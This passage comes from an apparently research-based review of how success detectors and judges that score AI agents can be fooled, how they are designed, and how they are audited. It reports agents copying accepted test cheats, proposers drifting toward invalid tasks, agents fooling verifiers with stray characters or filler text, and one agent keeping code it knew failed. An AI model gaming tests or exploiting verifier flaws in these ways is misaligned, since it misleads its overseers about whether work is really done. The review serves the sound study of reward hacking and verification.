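| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that such rankings may depend on the setting and cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

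Agents who see the record might cheat because they infer that cheating is allowed or because they learn how to do it. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying of that cheat from 96% to 68%. This is stronger evidence that the label matters than the agents' written explanations, which often cited the acceptance but may leave out the real causes. Yet most agents also copied cheats labelled as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. No honest solution could pass, so even a rejected cheat gave them a working method.

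The effect lasted only under some conditions. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds without any labels, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

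An honest agent's warning in the team chat helped much more before the cheat was accepted than after. Following the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

Vaid chose tasks with faulty tests and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates don't predict how often this happens in normal use. But some self-training systems show agents earlier work that passed, as Voyager does with the programs in its skill library. If one of those programs cheats, the model can copy it immediately, long before any training update makes the behaviour common. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat stored in a shared memory or a training set has lasting effects.

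### Could the proposer learn to exploit the detector?

The task proposer is often trained too, and its reward usually depends on the detector's verdicts as well. *Propose, Solve, Verify* warns that an exploitable verifier can corrupt both the agent's training and the choice of tasks. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), a common proposer reward is the one used in Absolute Zero, which is 1 minus the share of attempts that pass, or 0 if all or none pass.

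Wrong passes let impossible tasks earn this reward too. If the agent makes eight attempts at such a task, and the detector wrongly passes each one with probability f, the proposer's expected reward is

(1 − f) − (1 − f)⁸

| Chance that an attempt wrongly passes | Proposer's expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.13 |
| 15% | 0.58 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

An impossible task can therefore earn the same reward, 0.65, as a good task that the agent really completes 26% of the time, so the reward does not steer the proposer toward the good one.

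The balance may shift towards impossible tasks as the agent improves. The agent completes the possible tasks more often, so the proposer gets less reward for them, while the reward for impossible ones stays the same. But if the agent learns to trigger the false pass on an impossible task almost every time, the reward for that task drops to about 0.05. If this argument is right, the proposer will drift towards tasks that the detector sometimes passes wrongly, and away from those it almost always passes wrongly.

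When Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues train on programming problems, the proposer earns a reward of 1 if the agent's program passes some, but not all, of the tests. If one test has a wrong expected output and the rest are right, a correct program fails only that test, so the proposer gets the full reward. A proposer that writes its own tests could therefore earn reward by including a mistake in them.

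The evidence that proposers drift this way is less direct. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, examined R-Zero, which labels its own mathematics questions by majority vote. They had GPT-5.6 Sol check 200 questions from each round, and it judged 76.5% valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. The rest had missing conditions, contradictions or similar flaws. If a flaw leaves a question with no right answer, any answer that passes is a false positive.

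R-Zero's filter, which keeps questions whose answers partly agree, made the problem worse. Only 27.6% of the questions it kept in the fifth round were valid. These figures imply that it kept invalid questions about 1.7 times as often as valid ones. Flawed questions probably divide the answers as difficult ones do.

The invalid questions also harmed the agent. Li, Huang and colleagues trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The second model averaged 49.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks, and the first 46.5%. In a longer, ten-round run, R-Zero's agent ended 11.6 points below the model it had started from.

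None of this proves that the proposer learned to exploit the vote. A small model may simply make more mistakes when it writes harder questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol may misjudge some of them. The clearest test would compare this proposer with one that wrote equally difficult questions but received no reward from the vote.

Proposers can produce bad tasks even when the detector makes no mistakes. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* reports that invented problems got worse even though the proof checker Lean verified every proof. The problems grew long and convoluted, and over 80% of them came to ask for a proof that at least one of several statements was true. Similarly, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reports that R-Zero's questions became harder mainly by becoming longer. A better detector would not fix this, because these proposers exploited the measure of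 difficulty.

There is good evidence that proposers drift towards useless or invalid tasks, but no clear demonstration that one has learned to propose tasks on which the detector wrongly reports success. The argument remains untested for robots and computer agents. Some designers already guard against part of the risk. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, the proposer gets no reward for a task whose completion the system can't verify, and the agent doesn't train on it. This removes tasks the system recognises as uncheckable, but not those whose checks run normally and give the wrong result.

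## What makes a detector harder to satisfy falsely?

A detector is harder to satisfy falsely if it fixes its criteria before seeing the attempt and checks the agent's claims against evidence the agent didn't write. It also helps if the detector can look for evidence that the recording lacks. Designs with these features pass far fewer failed attempts than a single prompted judge. But they can reject many real successes, and researchers have used only a few of them to train agents.

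### One web task through the Universal Verifier

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe the Universal Verifier, which Microsoft built to judge agents that browse the web. In one example, the agent has to find the men's face wash that GQ or Men's Health considers best and buy it on Amazon. The verifier judges the attempt in separate steps:

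1. A model reads the task, but not the attempt, and writes a rubric. The agent should identify the right face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the last step before an irreversible action such as paying.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. One screenshot gets 10 for identifying the face wash and 0 for the other criteria, while the last one gets 10 for the purchase. The verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion.
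3. A model scores the rubric from the agent's actions and words alone, then again with the chosen screenshots. If the two conflict, the screenshots decide. Here the agent had written the brand name Cardon as "Caron", and it lost a point.
4. A model searches the attempt for side effects that nobody asked for.
5. The verifier returns a process score, which is the share of the available points that the agent earned, and an outcome verdict, which is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

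An early version wrote and scored the rubric in one call, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent could already satisfy. Writing the rubric first removes this bias, but a rubric written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do wrong, so the verifier needs a separate search for side effects. In another task, the agent only had to compare delivery times for a car part at two online shops. The search found that the agent had also put the part in its shopping cart.

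Unlike ZeroGUI's judge, the Universal Verifier reads the agent's words, because on many web tasks the answer is all the user receives. It treats those words as claims to check. One agent reported that a model improved an image-captioning score by 6.2%, but the page the agent had opened gave 2.8%.

The process score and the outcome verdict differ mainly when something outside the agent's control blocks the agent. If Amazon had required a login the agent didn't have, the agent could have reported this clearly, earned full process credit, and still failed on the outcome. A system that sometimes proposes infeasible tasks can therefore use the process score to reward an honest report without recording the task as done.

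### When the rubric asks for too much

Models often write rubrics with requirements that are not in the task, which Rosset and colleagues call phantom criteria. One task was to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent earned 5 of 9 points (56%) and failed because the pass mark was 80%. Without the three phantom criteria, it earned 5 of 6 points (83%) and passed.

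Phantom criteria cause false negatives, as do the overly strict generated tests in VerifierBench. To avoid phantom criteria, the team told the rubric writer to include only what the task requires.

Better rubrics also penalize each mistake only once. In one task, an agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname, and it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for choosing the wrong singer, but not for then looking up that singer's net worth. The outcome still counts as a failure because the user gets the wrong answer. The team informally estimates that better rubrics account for about half of the verifier's improvement during development.

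### Fewer false passes, at a price

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two earlier judges. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark receives the agent's final answer and, by default, up to 30 screenshots in a single call. WebJudge lists the task's key points, selects the most relevant screenshots and reads the agent's actions but not its final answer.

The team's own experts labelled the first set of 140 attempts, which the team also used while developing the verifier. Outside annotators labelled the second set of 106.

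| Judge and model | Failures passed, first set | Successes rejected, first set | Failures passed, second set | Successes rejected, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

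The Universal Verifier had the lowest false-positive rate on both sets, but it rejected about a third of the real successes. The true share may be higher, because the annotators saw the verifier's verdicts before giving the labels used for the second set. Measured against the labels they gave before seeing the verdicts, it rejected 62% of successes and passed 5% of failures.

The published figures imply that about one in six attempts in the second set succeeded. At that rate, only about 60% of the attempts that the Universal Verifier passed had succeeded, compared with less than a quarter of those passed by the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o.

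### Is a stronger model enough?

The earlier judges originally used older models than the Universal Verifier, so the team also ran them with GPT-5.2. On the first set, the change cut the WebVoyager judge's false-positive rate from 45% to 10% but raised its false-negative rate from 24% to 44%. Its Cohen's kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.43, still well below the Universal Verifier's 0.64. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier's advantage comes from its design.

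The team also ran the Universal Verifier with GPT-4o. Combining the two experiments separates the effect of the model from that of the design. The GPT-5.2 figures for the Universal Verifier differ slightly from those above because they come from a different run.

| First set | WebVoyager judge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Failures passed, GPT-4o | 45% | 36% |
| Failures passed, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 0% |
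| Successes rejected, GPT-4o | 24% | 12% |
| Successes rejected, GPT-5.2 | 44% | 28% |

The stronger model mostly made both judges stricter, so they passed fewer failures and rejected more successes. The better design reduced both kinds of error with either model. But the stronger model lowered the false-positive rate by about 35 percentage points and the better design by only about 10, so the very low rate is due more to the model than to the design. A better rubric didn't make up for a weak model. GPT-4o still passed 34% of failures when it scored with rubrics that GPT-5.2 had written.

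The detector that agrees most with people may not be the best one for training. With the same rubrics, GPT-5.1 had the highest agreement, a kappa of 0.74, but passed 12% of failed attempts. GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.68 and passed 3.4%. On a task where 10% of attempts succeed, about 44% of GPT-5.1's passes would be correct at those error rates, compared with about 71% of GPT-5.4's.

Making a detector stricter can raise its precision but cause it to miss many more successes. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains a judge for computer programs, penalising false passes raised precision from 77.8% to 81.0% but cut recall from 76.7% to 62.9%. Comparing recall at the same false-positive rate helps distinguish a better judge from a stricter one. *SeekJudge* (2026) does this by moving the pass mark of a judge that gives numerical scores. On AgentRewardBench, its judge recognised 70% of successes,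 while an earlier judge, CUAJudge, recognised 54% at the same false-positive rate.

### Looking inside the application

VeriCUA, a system by Sun, Yu and colleagues, inspects the application after the attempt ends to gather evidence that screenshots lack. It first looks at the available programs, folders and database layouts to find, for example, where a notes app stores its notes. It then writes a rubric and chooses its checks one at a time, looking at the screen or inspecting files and databases with read-only tools.

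VeriCUA can use the agent's own report to decide where to look, but not to confirm that a requirement was met. It can confirm a requirement from one reading of stored data, but needs two separate checks to reject one. If the evidence doesn't show whether the task was completed, VeriCUA abstains.

In one phone task, the agent had to record a single video but recorded three clips. VeriCUA found all three in the phone's media store, but the other two detectors passed the attempt. One was a vision judge that saw only the final screenshot, and the other was a generated verifier, a program that the model wrote without first inspecting the application. All three detectors used Gemini 3 Flash. The comparison table counts abstentions as failures.

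| Environment | Detector | False-positive rate | Recall | Attempts decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | Vision judge | 15.4% | 69.7% | 100% |
| | Generated verifier | 16.9% | 84.8% | 100% |
| | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 87.9% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | Vision judge | 27.9% | 75.0% | 100% |
| | Generated verifier | 25.9% | 78.1% | 100% |
| | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 71.3% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | Vision judge | 24.8% | 60.0% | 100% |
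| | Generated verifier | 21.7% | 72.5% | 100% |
| | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 60.0% | 70% |

VeriCUA's advantage over the generated verifier was largest on ScienceBoard, where programs written without inspecting the software sometimes looked for data in the wrong place. On OSWorld, VeriCUA's actual false-positive rate may be lower than the table shows. Sun, Yu and colleagues report that the official check misjudged roughly 18 of the 28 attempts counted as VeriCUA's false positives.

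VeriCUA abstained on 18% to 30% of attempts. Its verdicts on the rest were right 95% of the time on AndroidWorld, 89% on OSWorld and 92% on ScienceBoard. Leaving the undecided attempts out of training is safer than treating them as failures, which would discourage any real successes among them. But if VeriCUA can't read an application's data, the agent may learn nothing from practising there, no matter how often it succeeds.

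Access to stored data mainly reduced the number of abstentions. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA gave a verdict on 45% of attempts and recognised 58% of successes when it could check only the screen. When it could also check files and databases, it gave a verdict on 82% of attempts and recognised 88% of successes. It produced three false positives in each setting.

The procedure helps much less with recordings, where the detector can't collect new evidence. On 1,019 recordings with human labels, VeriCUA's balanced accuracy was 0.86, compared with 0.88 for a single call to the same model and 0.90 for a single call to Claude Opus 4.8. On the 284 hardest recordings, the figures were 0.68, 0.65 and 0.70, in the same order. If the evidence is fixed, a stronger model can do as well as a more elaborate procedure.

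A detector can learn to choose what to inspect. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), whose system is also called VeriCUA, trained a small judge to direct another model that operates the application. Without this training, the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference verdicts about 70% of the time on average across three benchmarks, and GPT-5.4 in the same role agreed 68% of the time. Training raised the small judge's agreement to 74%.

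In one example, a presentation must have notes on every slide. GPT-5.4 called for a slide-by-slide comparison and never gave a verdict. The trained judge looked for a single slide without notes, which is enough to prove failure.

### Making the detector show its evidence

A judge that can read all the evidence may still overlook it or accept a claim that the evidence doesn't support. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a detector that checks its own claims before using them. In one example, an agent had to track a user's spending and update a savings report. The agent replied only that it had done so.

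In Sauron, one model searches the log and the saved files and proposes claims, such as "the report gives Amazon spending as $1,147." Each claim must include the location of its source. The system retrieves that source and compares exact values mechanically. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model call checks it using only the claim and the cited passage. A criterion passes only if verified claims support it. In this example, the account data gave Amazon spending as $1,832.48, so the report failed the criterion that the two figures match.

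The team tested Sauron on 637 pairs of attempts. Each pair had a clean version and one where the team had inserted a fault, such as a fabricated claim or a save that silently failed. Sauron caught 97% of the faulty versions and flagged 2% of the clean ones. The next best detector, a version of the Autorubric judge that received the full log, caught 84% and flagged 13%.

Sauron's accuracy depends more on having the right evidence than on checking claims. In a test on 860 criteria, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in finding unmet criteria, was 0.96. Removing access to the log lowered the score by 0.15, while removing the checks on claims lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Those checks might matter more against an agent that has learned to write misleading text. Sanayei and colleagues haven't tested this, but they warn that such text could still mislead the models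 inside Sauron.

In the main test, Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 of 2,586 criteria. All but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. The rubrics in this test came with the tasks. Such disagreements would probably be more common if a proposer wrote vaguer tasks and a model then wrote the rubrics.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen et al., 2026) divides verification among six model roles. One role writes the conditions for success without seeing the agent's account, so the agent can't lower the standard to, say, passing the tests it was given. Another looks for conditions that are too weak or too strict. The others propose, run and review a check for each condition. Ordinary code then computes the verdict, which can be "unverified". The agent's log alone can never verify the final result.

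The team used this system to choose the best of five attempts at each command-line task. Of the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, it chose correctly on 30. LLM-as-a-Verifier, a scoring method using the same model, chose correctly on 24. Ties may explain part of the lead, because a choice counted as correct if any attempt tied for first place had succeeded.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make finer distinctions from the same evidence. It averages 20 possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each, instead of taking the most likely score. It also repeats the evaluation and splits it into several criteria. In 100 comparisons of one successful and one failed attempt, a judge with a five-point scale gave 88 ties and ranked the success higher 12 times. The 20-level version gave no ties, ranking the success higher 77 times and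 the failure higher 23 times.

These scores are better for ranking attempts than for passing or failing them. In the comparison by Sun, Chen and colleagues, 139 of 180 scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so a small change in the pass mark would reverse many verdicts.

Agent-as-a-Verifier also found a faulty solution that the benchmark's own tests had passed. The task was to write fast code for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalue and a matching vector, which together must satisfy a stated equation. After trying 4,083 arrays, the verifier found one for which the code's answer did not satisfy the equation. The benchmark's tests had tried only one random matrix of each size. Sun, Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking, although an honest numerical mistake in code written for speed could look the same. The agent that wrote the code kept it even though its own stress test had reported a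 failure of this kind.

The team also replaced the verifier's model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with GPT-5.6 Terra on some tasks where Luna had made mistakes. Terra corrected errors in finding and using evidence. But both models approved a database recovery after checking it against the agent's own repaired copy, and both rejected a good video-processing program because it used a standard Python module that the task hadn't listed.

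### Which designs have trained an agent?

The designs differ greatly in what they need, and most of the evidence for them comes from finished attempts.

| Design | Access needed | Compute per attempt | Human work | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | Screenshots and actions | About 65 model calls for 47 screenshots | Three weeks of expert design | Filtering examples |
| VeriCUA (Sun, Yu and colleagues) | Recording or, for the best results, readable files and databases | 97 seconds on live phone tasks | Reading tools for each platform | None reported |
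| VeriCUA (Wang, Lu and colleagues) | The live application | Up to two rounds of inspection | Tasks with reliable checks, to train the judge | Reward |
| Sauron | Log and, if available, final state | 30 seconds in the fault tests | Rubrics supplied with the tasks | None reported |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | Log and a copy of the final files | Tens of minutes | Design of the roles and evidence rules | None reported |
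| LLM-as-a-Verifier | Log or video, ideally with token probabilities | Seconds per comparison | Criteria for each domain | Supplement to a true reward |

Some of these designs could be too slow to use for training. At 20 minutes per attempt, Agent-as-a-Verifier would need 4,000 hours to check the 12,000 attempts in Zhou, Levine and colleagues' experiment. VeriCUA takes 97 seconds per attempt and would need about 320 hours. Running the checks in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total compute.

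Human design work is harder to speed up, though AI can do some of it. An expert developed the Universal Verifier's roughly 2,000 lines of prompts over 32 experiments. Claude Opus 4.6, starting without those prompts, reached about 70% of the expert's quality in about a day. It improved further when it started from the expert's version, but part of that gain could be chance, since kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 with identical prompts.

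Only the Universal Verifier has a documented use on tasks that a model proposed. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5.4 agent attempt such tasks on live websites, then trained smaller agents to imitate the attempts that passed. An attempt needed a process score of at least 0.8 and had to pass separate checks on efficiency and on stopping before irreversible actions. On simulated websites, the team checked changes to the database instead.

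Filtering a strong agent's attempts is easier than rewarding a weak agent. On the second set in Rosset and colleagues' study, the process score passed 20% of poor attempts and rejected 29% of good ones. At those rates, if 80% of a strong agent's attempts were good, about 93% of the attempts that passed would be good. If only 10% of a weak agent's attempts were good, about 28% of those that passed would be good.

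Kwok and colleagues added scores from LLM-as-a-Verifier to the true reward for a simulated robot task, and the final success rate rose from 69% to 76%. The true reward still distinguished success from failure, which probably limited the harm from any wrong scores. *Learning What to Change* (2026) also protects its reward from a lenient judge. A program checks an educational agent's work for serious violations, and any violation reduces the whole reward to zero. Otherwise, a judge scores the work and must cite evidence by identifier. The system rejects identifiers that don't exist, but a valid one can still point to evidence that doesn't support the score.

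Wang, Lu and colleagues ran the most direct test of using a better detector as the reward. They trained the same agent on OSWorld tasks with different detectors, changing nothing else. Rewards from their trained judge raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of four tries by 3.2 percentage points, or about 9 of 280 tasks. On tasks involving several applications, which the agent hadn't practised, the gain was 5.4 points, or 4 of 74 tasks.

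The judge was trained on OSWorld's own checks, which newly invented tasks lack. In other environments, this training raised its agreement with the reference verdicts from 73.5% to 77.5% on phone tasks, but only from 61.5% to 62.8% on web tasks.

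## How do designers audit a detector, and what can an audit miss?

To audit a success detector, reviewers judge a sample of attempts it has already judged and count its mistakes. A careful audit gives a fair estimate of the detector's error rates for one agent, on one set of tasks, at one point in training. It can miss rare errors, errors the agent hasn't yet learned to cause, and errors that the reviewers also make.

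### Choosing and weighting the sample

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts at self-proposed tasks and the detector passes 1,000. A random sample of 400 attempts for review would include only about 40 passes. Because false passes harm training more than false fails do, it is better to review 300 passes and 100 fails.

Oversampling the passes also makes exploits easier to find. In the earlier cup example, a cup held in front of the shelf accounted for 1% of attempts before training but about 8% of passes. Reviewing 300 random attempts would turn up about three held cups, while reviewing 300 random passes would turn up about 23.

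Reviewers should see the task and the attempt, but not the detector's verdict. They also need an option for cases that the evidence doesn't settle. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gave its reviewer a "can't tell" option and deliberately included borderline cases in the sample.

Suppose the reviewers find that 60 of the 300 attempts marked as passes were failures and 2 of the 100 marked as fails were successes. The designer then scales the counts in each group up to the group's real size.

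| | Detector passes | Detector fails |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Reviewed | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong verdicts found | 60 | 2 |
| Wrong verdicts expected overall | 200 | 180 |

The detector's precision is 80%. It passes 800 of about 980 real successes, so its recall is 82%. It also passes 200 of about 9,020 failures, a false-positive rate of 2.2%. Without the scaling, the same reviews would give a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 38%.

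The recall estimate is much less certain than the precision estimate. With 2 errors in 100 reviewed fails, the 95% interval for the error rate among fails runs from about 0.2% to 7%. At 7%, the detector would have missed about 630 successes, and recall would be only 56%.

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, used this design to audit a judge that looks for violations. An expert who couldn't see the verdicts reviewed 50 attempts that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had cleared. The expert confirmed 36 of the flags and found no violations among the cleared attempts, so the measured recall was 100%. But a sample of 50 with no violations can't rule out a violation rate of nearly 6% among cleared attempts. At that rate, recall across all the attempts in the group would be about 82%.

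An audit also has to check the verdict that training uses. In *VADE* (2026), a judge scored answers to finance and law questions item by item, and an answer passed only if every item passed. Reviewers agreed with the judge on 96.7% of items but upheld only 24 of the 30 whole-answer passes. The whole-answer figure is the relevant one for a system that rewards whole answers.

### How much does a clean audit prove?

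If a share p of all passes are false, the chance of finding none in n independent reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. When the reviews find none, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, or roughly 3/n.

| Passes reviewed, none false | Share of passes that could still be false |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If reviewers check 300 passes and find no false ones, the detector's false-pass rate could still be about 1%. An exploit that accounts for one pass in a thousand has only a 26% chance of appearing in the sample.

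The calculation assumes that the reviewed passes are independent, but passes from the same task often aren't. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rule-based answer checkers in which errors on eight attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, 300 passes in groups of eight carry about as much information as 64 independent ones, and an audit that finds no errors is still consistent with an error rate of up to 4.6%. Reviewing only one pass per task avoids most of this loss of information.

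The Universal Verifier's false-positive rate of 0.01 also warrants caution, because it rests on few failures. Rosset and colleagues measured it on 140 attempts, but only failed attempts can become false positives, and their published rates are consistent with a total of 59 failures. One false positive in 59 would be 1.7%, so 0.01 must be an average over their three runs, each probably with zero or one false positive. Rerunning the verifier on the same failures doesn't enlarge the sample. For a run with no false positives, the two-sided 95% interval for the rate extends from 0% to 6.1%, and for a run with one, it extends from 0.04% to 9.1%.

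That range of false-positive rates matters on hard tasks. If an agent succeeds in 10% of attempts and the verifier accepts 68% of those successes, a false-positive rate of 1% gives a precision of 88%, while a rate of 9.1% gives a precision of 45%.

Few audits report an uncertainty interval. *Reveree* (2026), which diagnoses agents that reverse-engineer software, is an exception. Its rules made no errors in 60 checks, and it reports an interval of 94% to 100% for their accuracy.

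### Testing a verifier with altered solutions

Human review is slow, so designers also build cases whose correct verdict they already know. Froger and colleagues did this for Gaia2, the smartphone benchmark whose verifier compares an agent's actions with a recorded solution. They altered recorded solutions in ways they knew would keep them valid or make them invalid, then checked whether the verifier's verdict was correct.

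The verifier's rules suggest examples of such alterations. Swapping two actions that don't depend on each other or rewording an email without changing its meaning should still pass. Replying to the wrong email or booking a cab before asking the question that decides whether to book it should fail. A designer can rerun hundreds of these cases after every change to the verifier, much as programmers rerun unit tests.

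Froger and colleagues note that the tests catch only the mistakes someone thought of, and that altered solutions may not resemble what agents do. Sauron's test with inserted faults, described in the previous section, has the same limits. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that false-positive rates have to be measured on the agent's own errors, because a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its agent tends to make.

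Designers can also be too sure of what an alteration does. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a system that generates its own command-line tasks. Two annotators reviewed 200 altered examples without knowing the intended verdicts, and their final judgments differed from those verdicts in 2% of cases.

Froger and colleagues labelled 450 real attempts by hand. The verifier's precision was 0.99 and its recall 0.95, compared with 0.53 and 0.83 for a language model that judged everything in a single call. The published figures imply only one or two false passes among about 130 passes, so the true share of false passes could be around 4%.

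Even an audit that uses real attempts doesn't show what an agent will do after training against the verifier. The Gaia2 team found their verifier's most serious flaw, that the language model inside it accepted certain strings of code, when they used an early version as a reward.

### Why an audit goes out of date

A detector's false-positive rate is an average over different kinds of failure:

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

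Here each w is the share of failures that are of a given kind, and the f with the same number is the chance that the detector passes a failure of that kind. Training changes the shares, and in the cup example that change alone raised the rate from 6% to 95%. The proposer also changes the sum by adding tasks with new kinds of failure, which may have no reviewed examples.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a trained verifier that was accurate on a fixed set of mathematics answers. But the agent learned during training to fool it with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of meaningless text. An audit of ordinary wrong answers would contain few answers like these.

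Failures can also become harder to recognise as the agent improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models both to answer questions and to judge answers. The judges caught far fewer of the wrong answers from stronger models. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A detector's false-positive rate could therefore rise from 32% early in training to 83% later, although these figures compare different models, not earlier and later versions of one agent.

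Designers can't easily predict when an agent will start exploiting a detector's flaws. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method for planting known biases in a judge to see when an agent exploits them. According to Gupta and Joshi, agents exploited six of the eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. An audit before step 68 would have been too early to catch any of the six.

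A designer therefore has to repeat the audit on recent attempts at recent tasks. At five minutes each, 400 reviews take about 33 hours, so ten audits during one training run would take about 330 hours. Between audits, designers can run quicker checks to see when a human audit is urgent.

### Checks that run throughout training

Designers can audit a detector by mixing in tasks for which hand-written programs also measure success, and keeping those tasks out of the training updates. If the agent's pass rate on these tasks rises according to the detector but stays flat according to the programs, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the detector. This check covers only tasks that people have written, and it becomes less independent if designers use it to choose which version of the agent to keep.

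Designers don't need a program to check the outcomes of infeasible tasks, because the pass rate on these tasks directly measures the false-positive rate for that kind of failure. A designer could plant 300 impossible requests among the proposer's tasks, such as opening a file that doesn't exist, and count the passes. Honest reports that a task is impossible need a separate category so that they don't count as false passes. The agent shouldn't train on the planted tasks, or it may learn to recognise them. Designers learn little from this check about near misses on feasible tasks, where the evidence looks much more like success.

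A second judge can cover all the tasks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the second judge's score peaked at 31%. It then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

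The warning sign is that the two scores move apart. A large gap could mean only that one judge is stricter, but a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the second judge's own errors might change as the agent changes. They also looked at the answers, which had become more alike and more like templates. Because the second judge cost 20 times as much per word, they used it for periodic checks and not as the reward.

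In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked the training judge against a panel of three models from different companies. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of newly credited rubric criteria that the whole panel rejected. Under a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. Under a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

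Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in the starting model's answers, and the stronger judge agreed on 92%. The audit ranked the two judges correctly, but it did not show that most of the weak judge's new credits would eventually be wrong.

A second judge that uses the same rubric can't detect what the rubric leaves out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, even when the stronger judge was used in training, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original model. Judges from different companies can also share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which the votes of nine leading models were equivalent to about two independent votes, and another in which an agent's answers fooled a judge that hadn't been used to train it.

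People can also read the passes that score highest. Training pushes the agent towards whatever scores well, so these passes are likely to include new exploits, many of them obvious to a reader. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of an agent's outputs had become the phrase "Thought Process:". Reading the top-scoring passes can reveal a new kind of error, but they aren't a random sample, so the designer still needs the random audit to estimate how common the error is.

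### What E-valuator guarantees

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee on how often a designer stops a good attempt by mistake. The method applies to detectors that score an attempt after every step. A designer might want to stop an attempt as soon as it looks hopeless, but every check is another chance to stop one that would have succeeded.

Let S₁ to Sₜ be the detector's scores up to step t. E-valuator computes

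Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ)

where p₀ is how likely those scores are in an attempt that will fail, and p₁ how likely they are in one that will succeed. A high value is evidence of failure. The true probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates the ratio from labelled attempts.

It then records the highest value of M that each success reached in a separate labelled set. It uses these values to pick a threshold that few successes exceed, with a margin for chance. E-valuator flags a new attempt if M ever exceeds this threshold.

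The designer chooses two numbers, α and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled attempts, the chance that the method ever flags a new successful attempt is at most α. This holds for attempts of any length, even if the estimated ratio is inaccurate.

In this form, E-valuator limits false negatives. It doesn't guarantee that any failures will be caught, so a rule that never flagged anything would meet the guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a designer can swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead, which is usually more useful for a training reward. The designer then needs at least 299 labelled failures to hold the rate of missed failures to 1% with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic used to support a 1% limit from 300 clean reviews.

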